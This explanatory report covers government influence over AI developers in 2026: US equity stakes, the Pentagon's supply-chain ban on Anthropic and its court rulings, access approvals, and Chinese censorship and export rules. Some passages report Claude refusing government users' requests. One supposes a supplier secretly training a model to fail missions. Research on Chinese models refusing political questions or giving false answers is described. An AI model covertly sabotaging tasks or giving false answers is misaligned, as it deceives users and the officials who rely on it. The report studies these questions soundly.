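In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, agreed to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. To get approval, sellers had to give the government an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the proceeds, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

A 15 per cent share of $10 billion in chip sales to China would bring the US government $1.5 billion, so it gives up revenue whenever it refuses a licence on security grounds. The arrangement applies to chip makers and affects AI developers only by changing who can get chips. Chinese developers gain computing power if the sales go ahead. Some members of Congress have raised concerns about the president negotiating such terms with China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

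### Shares without votes, and influence without shares

A large shareholding can carry little control, as the US government's stake in Intel shows. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of the chip maker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Intel's filing describes the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or inside-information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*.

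The government was less passive in acquiring the stake. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later, Trump suggested that Intel hand over a tenth of the company, and Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The pressure came from the presidency and did not depend on owning shares.

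The US government holds a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions however little of the company it owns. The administration used this power to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The veto gives the government far more control over company decisions than owning a tenth of Intel does.

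The US government had influence over Nvidia without owning any shares in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November 2026 after a scandal over a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump personally contacted the company and senior officials gave assurances about national security, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*. Nvidia needs export licences, which gives its directors a strong reason to listen to the president, though the reports don't show that this determined the board's decision.

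### From OpenAI's 5 per cent to Senator Sanders's 50

On 2 June 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent of the largest AI companies' stock, paid in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans. Sanders argued that the public should share in the proceeds because AI is built on humanity's books, code, art and research.

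Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, and that he and Senator Sanders were not that far apart on economics. According to a column by Mike Dolan for Reuters, he spoke of "a partnership with the American public". Officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about giving up shares voluntarily. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had been pitching the idea privately before Sanders raised it publicly.

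According to Chivers's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026), by July OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5 per cent stake, without the board seats that Senator Sanders wants. Altman also suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Reports differ on whether the government has discussed a stake with Anthropic. The R Street Institute mentions accounts of preliminary talks, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that there had been none.

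By late November, Trump had turned to Nvidia, saying it was "probably not too late" to take a stake. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that this would be harder to arrange than the Intel deal, because Nvidia has no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares.

| Company or proposal | Size of stake | Control over the company | Position in early December 2026 |
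|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | None formally | Agreed in August 2025 |
| US Steel | One golden share | Veto over some decisions | In force, and used |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | No board seats | No reported transfer of shares |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% of each of the largest AI companies | Votes and board seats | Not law |
| Nvidia | Not stated | Not stated | Trump considering it, but not yet raised with the company |

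Owning half of a company's shares might not bring control. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. If all the other shares had equal votes, a fund that owned half of them would have about 25 per cent of the total vote, and a fund that owned 5 per cent would have about 2.5 per cent. Senator Sanders's bill would have to override such arrangements to give the public the say he intends.

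### Has control escalated as predicted?

Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast of gradual escalation. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, counted federal stakes in roughly 20 companies in June 2026 and 41 by December. Voluntary arrangements also became firmer. The six signatories of the September accord accepted the year-end deadline for hiring safety auditors, and on 3 December they agreed to aim to have independent board committees meet and review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

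The government has not increased its influence in every area. The November export rule that added licence requirements for chips also removed an earlier control on exporting model weights. The government's strongest tools would be a veto share, a board seat or a majority holding, and it has no reported use of these in any developer of leading models.

Cheng and Katzke were only partly right about the motive. They expected national security to drive each step, and it does explain the chip rules and some of the case for Intel. But Trump has defended stakes in AI companies mainly as a way to make Americans richer, at a time when many of his supporters were turning against the industry. Cheng and Katzke also expected legal and political obstacles to hold the government back. Instead, the administration has bought most of its stakes through negotiation and without approval from Congress, according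 to the Cato analyst Tad DeHaven. By contrast, Congress authorised the purchase of stakes in banks during the 2008 financial crisis.

The prediction of soft nationalisation is also easy to confirm, because Cheng and Katzke's list runs from ordinary contracts to full ownership, so almost any new dealings between a government and a developer would count. Most industries have regulators and government customers but are not called nationalised. The growth in government shareholdings is better evidence for their view, because earlier administrations rarely took stakes in companies outside a war or crisis.

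### What would the public get?

The government's stake in Intel was worth $36 billion by April 2026, about four times what the government paid. Trump told Fortune that he should have asked for more.

AI developers may not do as well. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose so much "a bailout in a blazer". This objection applies more to buying shares than to receiving them free, as the government would under OpenAI's offer or Senator Sanders's tax. But a small stake would bring in only a modest sum. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. A tax on AI companies could raise money without the government owning shares, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed one to pay for a universal basic income.

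Companies may gain more than the public from government stakes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a small public stake could give AI companies legitimacy with people who distrust them. It could also protect them politically, since giving up a few per cent may cost less than an antitrust case or a forced break-up. Kalash supports limited stakes but regards these benefits to companies as the main danger.

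### The referee's share in the team

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it regulates that developer strictly. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee with a stake in the teams. If the government held 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety order that delayed the next model and cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper. With a 50 per cent stake, it would lose $50 billion.

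Kalash proposes putting the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates AI or buys it. The proposal would cap or suspend the fund's votes and give the company no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law. This would separate the officials who manage the money from those who write the rules, but it would do less to restrain a president who can put pressure on both. The president may also have a private interest. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage them independently.

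The federal government would have some conflict of interest even without owning shares, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent and so already gains when AI companies do well. But the tax applies to all companies alike, while a stake in one developer gives officials a reason to favour it. Its competitors could reasonably fear losing contracts or licences to it.

Altman's proposal for a joint fund would remove the government's reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but not its reason to favour both over a newcomer. If the fund's shares carried votes, it would also make the developers less independent of one another. A fund that controlled every leading American developer could order them all to slow down together, which they can't agree to do themselves without antitrust risk. But whoever controlled the fund would have power over nearly all American frontier AI, and the rivals that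 might otherwise resist a seizure of power would answer to the same owner. Non-voting shares would avoid that danger, but the fund couldn't use them to make the developers slow down.

### Nationalising companies that fail

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders make a different case for public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They propose that the government take over leading AI developers if the companies never make enough money to survive.

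They argue that the business is weaker than it looks. An expensive frontier model loses most of its value within months, when a better one appears, and customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival or a free open model. Yet many people rely on these companies' products and would suffer if they disappeared.

Under the plan, each company would split in two. Its researchers would join a public agency like the national laboratories, with Congress overseeing their work. Its computing operations would run much like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Investors and executives would not get generous payouts, and salaries would fall to civil service levels. Schneier and Sanders expect the public agencies to aim for useful products instead of artificial general intelligence, and to avoid the cost of rival companies training ever larger models against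 each other.

The pay cut is a serious weakness. If other private developers were still hiring, many of the best researchers would probably leave, and the government would be left with a model that soon became outdated. Readers of Schneier's blog also objected that someone would buy the pieces of a failed company anyway, and that an administration might use a state AI agency to control people. Such a sale would increase concentration, though, if the buyer were another large AI company, which is the most likely buyer of a bankrupt developer's staff and contracts. The risk of an administration misusing the agency depends on whether Congress would really control it, and there is some reason to doubt that, because the administration took its recent stakes without asking Congress.

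Investors had not rejected Anthropic by December 2026. They were buying its newly listed shares, and in the summer the company had been on course for its first profitable quarter. OpenAI is a more plausible candidate for a rescue because of its heavy losses. Kalash would rule out an automatic rescue for any company in which the government has a stake, because private investors would otherwise keep the gains and leave taxpayers with the losses. In return for support, the state could ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and for guarantees that public services could keep using the company's models if it failed.

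### The case against any public stake

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects all of these arrangements, from full ownership to small "partnerships". He thinks they all rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that nobody knows in advance which methods and products will work, so many companies have to try different ones and some have to fail. Once the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which companies and technologies deserve support, and companies put their effort into pleasing officials.

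His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set routes and fares for U.S. airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the board in the 1970s, concluded that it protected established airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. But the board didn't own the airlines, so the example counts against close regulation as much as against public ownership.

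Thierer worries most about speech. A government that can keep a steel plant open through its special share could use a stake in an AI company to influence what its models tell people about politics. This objection is strong against golden shares and board seats but weaker against a non-voting stake in a separate fund, although Thierer would reply that any partnership gives officials another way to influence the company. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company.

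Yet Thierer also describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. The government owned no part of those companies, or of Nvidia when Trump wanted its chief executive back. Refusing public stakes would remove one source of pressure on AI developers, but officials could still pressure them through licences and contracts.

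## What happens when a government gives a developer orders?

A developer can refuse, but it may lose much more than the contract in dispute. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, barred Anthropic from defence work after the company insisted on two limits on military use of its AI. One court found that the government had acted illegally, but another upheld a parallel ban under a different law. That year officials also gained a say in who could use new models, mostly through arrangements that the White House called voluntary.

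### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and relations were good. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Military users could use Claude for some things that ordinary customers couldn't, including offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

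In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could lawfully buy records of people's movements and purchases. Its analysts could never read them all, but an AI could use them to build a profile of every citizen without anyone breaking the law.

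Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was installed. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably not have known unless someone told it.

### A threat to ban and a threat to compel

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said many other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

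The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to fill defence orders ahead of others. It applies most easily when the government wants more of something a company already makes, or wants it sooner. Hegseth's demand was different because Anthropic had never offered Claude to the military without these limits. If a model's training made it refuse certain tasks, the company might have had to train a new one. The government never carried out this threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Act covers such a demand.

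The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. Lin later took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. Both threats make sense, though, as ways to pressure Anthropic into signing.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that depended on it, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. The government's lawyers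 later conceded that no statute authorised this wider boycott.

The formal designations, dated 3 March, rested on two statutes. They were the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

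### Why a California court ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Lin's main constitutional ground was the First Amendment, which stops the government from punishing people and companies for their speech. The private negotiations had stayed respectful, and nobody in the department had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The punishment came a day after Amodei's statement, and Michael complained in his assessment about Anthropic's hostility "through the press". The government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not shown this.

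She also found a breach of due process, because Anthropic had no notice of the case against it and no chance to answer before the measures took effect.

The designation also failed under the statute, section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, which have little in common with openly insisting on a contract term. The department also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. Hegseth did not explain why milder measures would fail, and the risk assessment came from the man negotiating the contract, not from the under secretary for intelligence as required.

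Judge Lin left the government free to stop buying Claude, choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Why a Washington court ruled against it

Less than a month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it.

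Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, under this holding, Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. The majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

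| Question | California, section 3252 | Washington, 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes, in effect, because the law targets sabotage and subversion | No |
| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, because Anthropic had no prior hearing | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
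| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The different wording of the statutes explains much of this split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the two courts also interpreted the same history differently. The majority noted Claude's refusals of requests from government users and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. It concluded that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

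Lin found these incidents much less significant. The refusals in her record came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned one use of Claude in military operations while talking with a software vendor. Nobody showed that the company tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

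Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but during the litigation the government dropped its claim that the company could alter a model already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply altered versions later. That risk is real, since a tester may miss a hidden change in a new model, but it applies to every AI supplier, and the department tests each new version of Claude before using it.

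Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, and that she did not believe Congress had intended this.

### Where the case stands

The ban covers work for the department, including work by its contractors, but not work for the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

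Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, contractors have to treat the ban as binding until the court acts, even though Anthropic won in California.

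### Orders and requests about new models

The government was also getting involved in deciding who could use new models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes the order as a way to advance innovation, strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure, and mentions no new duty for developers.

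By contrast, Anthropic blocked Mythos and Fable for all its customers that month because of an order, although the order concerned only foreign nationals. An online service may be unable to tell reliably which of its users are foreign, including those inside the United States, so an order about some customers can end up affecting everyone. The Fable line was soon back on the market, with a newer version on public sale by early September.

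OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because customers see the same result whether a developer holds back a model on its own judgement, on official advice or under pressure.

By July the government's role had grown. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described a CNBC report that officials were dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously drawn up the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak themselves, but now they needed government approval for them. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

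The testing framework that the White House completed in August was also voluntary. It was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News reported, so outsiders could not check which tests a model had to pass or what happened to a developer that declined to take part.

| Measure in 2026 | Formal status | What refusing could cost a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation under the 2018 Act | Legally binding, and upheld in court | It has no right to refuse, and loses defence work |
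| Order on foreign access to Mythos and Fable | An order, which Anthropic obeyed | Probably legal penalties |
| Executive order of 2 June | Binding on federal agencies | Nothing directly |
| Approval of partner lists | Voluntary, according to the White House | Officials' goodwill, and perhaps more |
| Testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Unclear |

Within a day of Anthropic's public refusal, the administration had tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. Other developers could take this into account when deciding whether to turn down a voluntary request from the same administration, even if officials didn't repeat the threat.

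Judge Lin could review Hegseth's boycott because Hegseth had published a clear and final command, even though he announced it on social media and had no legal authority to impose it. If an official privately asked for one organisation to be left off a partner list, a judge might have nothing to review, and the organisation might never hear about the request.

### Several suppliers and no off switch

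Also in June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that sets rules for how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum, which the White House blamed for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. Agencies must now quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, and adapt open-source technology as well as commercial products.

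The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. It doesn't directly regulate companies that sell nothing to the government. Agencies would normally apply it to suppliers through contracts, so a developer could decline to sign, but after signing it could not withdraw the system in protest.

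The case for this rule is strong. If an air-defence unit relies on a model to track incoming missiles, the supplier shouldn't be able to switch it off during an attack because of an argument about terms. But the rule also covers modifications, including repairs, so a developer that discovered a way for an enemy to trick its model would need permission before installing a fix. The unit could be left exposed if the department was slow to approve it.

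The memorandum does not settle the dispute over surveillance either. The White House promises that the national security agencies will never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic objected to surveillance that might be lawful because the law had not yet adapted to AI.

### Should a company's terms bind an elected government?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to pay for a war, but neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product will support, some authority over national defence passes to its executives, and their judgement might be worse than the military's. Another company might refuse to support the defence of an ally because it had customers in the attacking country.

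Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the department can't plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Michael told the court, for example, that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, but a commander under fire could not wait for that call.

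Anthropic's defenders can accept most of this and still object to "all lawful uses". The executive branch usually decides first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not rule for years. Soldiers and officials might refuse an illegal order, and if AI replaces them, a supplier's limits could replace part of that lost protection. Those limits would matter most for uses against a country's own citizens, where an elected leader is most tempted to abuse power.

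These arguments support some kinds of refusal more than others. A company that declines a contract, or states its limits before signing, gives the government time to look elsewhere. If a company secretly trained its model to fail on missions the company disliked, commanders would find out only when people were already in danger. Anthropic openly stated its limits and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which is much closer to declining business than to sabotage.

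A contract is still a poor way to set limits on domestic surveillance. Anthropic could not see whether the department kept to the contract's terms, and those terms would not have bound any other supplier. If Congress banned a particular use, the ban would apply to every developer and agency and would have the democratic authority that a company's policy lacks. The dispute arose partly because Congress had not decided what the limits should be.

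### Does competition protect the developer that refuses?

Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows how competition weakens a refusal. OpenAI had its own deal within hours of the ban, and by May the department had agreements with eight companies. If each of eight developers independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing a demand, the chance that at least one would accept would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if there were only one developer.

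A sole supplier's refusal would carry more weight, but the government would also have a stronger reason to force it to comply. With eight suppliers, it's hard to argue that the military can't manage without one of them. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyers made a similar argument to the appeals court, saying the department could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs. Competition therefore makes a developer less able to block a use by refusing, but it should strengthen the developer's case for being left alone. The appeals court nevertheless upheld the ban.

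Replacing a supplier also takes time. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. A month into the dispute, it was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The delay gave Anthropic little leverage, because Hegseth had ordered the company to keep providing service during the changeover.

Refusal would work better if developers refused together. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned Lin that the government's measures would discourage open debate about AI's dangers, and staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. They acted in a personal capacity, while OpenAI itself was selling to the department. Executives at other developers could also see how much refusal might cost. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its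 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the original agreement. Lin's injunction kept the broadest measures from taking effect, so most of that loss had not occurred.

### The effects on safety and access

Neither court found that Anthropic's limits prevented an unlawful killing or an abusive surveillance programme, or caused a military operation to fail. The dispute may matter more for how developers train future models. Under the Washington ruling, a developer that teaches its model to refuse a task the department considers authorised and necessary can count as a supply-chain risk, even if it acts openly and in good faith.

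This could undermine one of the main safeguards against an AI-enabled coup, which is to train military AI to refuse illegal orders. A cautious supplier might remove such refusals from its military models to avoid being banned. It could ask for a contract that explicitly allows the refusals, but the department could reject that term, as it rejected Anthropic's. The ruling is about procurement and doesn't stop developers from keeping safeguards in the models they sell to other customers.

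Testing models before release could make them safer if it finds dangerous abilities in time. Officials may also know about threats that a company doesn't, which is a reason to give them some say in who gets an unusually powerful hacking tool. But with the framework unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell whether a model was delayed because it failed a test or because an official disliked the developer.

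The government's own access grew even as it punished Anthropic. In April the company was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports cited by Lin. By July the government reportedly also had a say in which private organisations could use such models. This moves some power from companies to the state without spreading it more widely. It also brings the United States closer to giving a president exclusive access to the best AI.

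So far the access decisions concern a few restricted models, and the public can usually use models with similar abilities within months. But an organisation that is refused access may not be able to find out whether Anthropic or an official refused it, or how to appeal.

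## How does state influence differ in China, Europe, the Gulf and India?

China's government has far more power to compel AI developers than European or Indian governments do, but it leaves most decisions about research and products to private firms. Europe and India mainly offer developers computing power, while Gulf states gain influence by investing in American developers and hosting their data centres. All of these efforts depend partly on chips whose export the United States controls.

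| Place | What the state can compel | What it pays for | What a developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Political content limits, filing before launch, and approval of some foreign deals | Minority stakes and computing power | Little on politics, but much on research and products |
| European Union | Legal duties under the AI Act | Public computing centres | Public support, but not the law |
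| Gulf states | Compliance with local law by data centres on their territory | Shares in American developers, and data centres | The money, if other investors will replace it |
| India | Compliance with general law and the terms of public support | Subsidised computing power | The support, if it can afford chips without it |

### Filing a chatbot with the Chinese government

China has no single AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China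 before launch.

China's filing requirement has not kept the number of generative AI services small. By 28 February 2026, 796 had completed the process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Apps that connect to a model already on file can register with a local office instead of filing, which gives start-ups a reason to build on an established developer's model.

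China's government sets limits on what chatbots can say, and companies do the censoring. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, at least 96 per cent of a chatbot's training material must count as safe, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of prompts designed to draw out banned content. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft these rules, according to 24.KG's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The government added rules on ethics reviews of AI in March 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

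### Small stakes in private companies

In *Built and Owned* (2026), the data firm WireScreen traced who owned the Chinese operating companies of five leading start-ups. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, held 81.6 per cent of its operating company. A national AI fund held only 0.28 per cent but was reportedly the only outside investor with a vote. The fund can't outvote Liang, so its stake probably matters more as a formal connection to the company than as a way to control it.

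Moonshot's share register lists no government bodies, but WireScreen traced each shareholder back to its own investors and found 18 government bodies that together held 18.1 per cent. If a city owns half of a fund that holds 10 per cent of a company, this method counts the city as holding 5 per cent, even if the fund's manager casts all the votes. The figure is therefore a better measure of the state's financial stake than of its control over the company.

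State investors can also offer resources that a startup may not be able to get with money alone. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company with a huge cloud business, became a Moonshot shareholder in May 2026. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects the partnership to give Moonshot steadier computing power and access to hundreds of millions of users. Moonshot could legally ignore a small shareholder's advice, but doing so would be harder if that shareholder also supplied its computing power.

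Liang could refuse more easily because he was rich. He supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round, according to the South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. In earlier reports, a state chip fund was expected to lead the round.

Chinese developers also depend on one another. Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups that WireScreen examined and Alibaba in three, and both companies also build their own frontier models. These seven companies are therefore not seven independent developers.

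### What can leave China

The biggest change in 2026 was that China tightened control over companies, people and technology leaving the country. On 27 April the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company registered in Singapore, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under investment rules from 2021.

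It is less clear how far the state controls smaller foreign investments. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* cites an April Bloomberg report that the NDRC had told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to reject American money unless they had approval. In May the NDRC denied ever requiring companies to refuse foreign investment, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. Both accounts could be accurate if officials gave informal advice instead of an order.

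Informal control reportedly also extends to staff. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) reports that people doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. China had long held the passports of academics and state employees, but applying such limits to private AI companies was new. TNW's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the policy as an exit ban without judicial review.

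On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The controls would cover the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Putting such a model on foreign servers would count as an export. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

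The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the registration requirement as a way for officials to collect data before they decide what to license. Under the draft, open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the announcement, so the draft did not stop open releases. If the rules become final, the government will have the legal power to restrict such releases.

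### Steering instead of seizing

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls China's approach "state steering". Beijing can use licences, purchasing and computing power to direct a company, so it has little need to take the company over. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the company valuable. According to the article, Beijing would probably take harder measures only in exceptional conditions, such as a war over Taiwan or a developer becoming indispensable and resisting guidance.

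This leaves private firms with real choices. Liang told investors that he put research on artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term profit and planned to keep making open models, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. But no Chinese developer has fought the state in court as Anthropic did, and how much one could refuse remains largely untested.

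### Political refusals

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

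Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. A user who knows nothing about Liu could believe this, whereas a refusal would at least show that information is missing.

Training data alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Each model's refusals differed much less between Chinese and English than refusals did between Chinese and American models. That gap between models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's university origins may explain why it refused less.

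The results of comparing whole groups of models can also depend on which models the researchers choose. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the same model nearly identical requests. For example, a request for help organising a march might be set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China.

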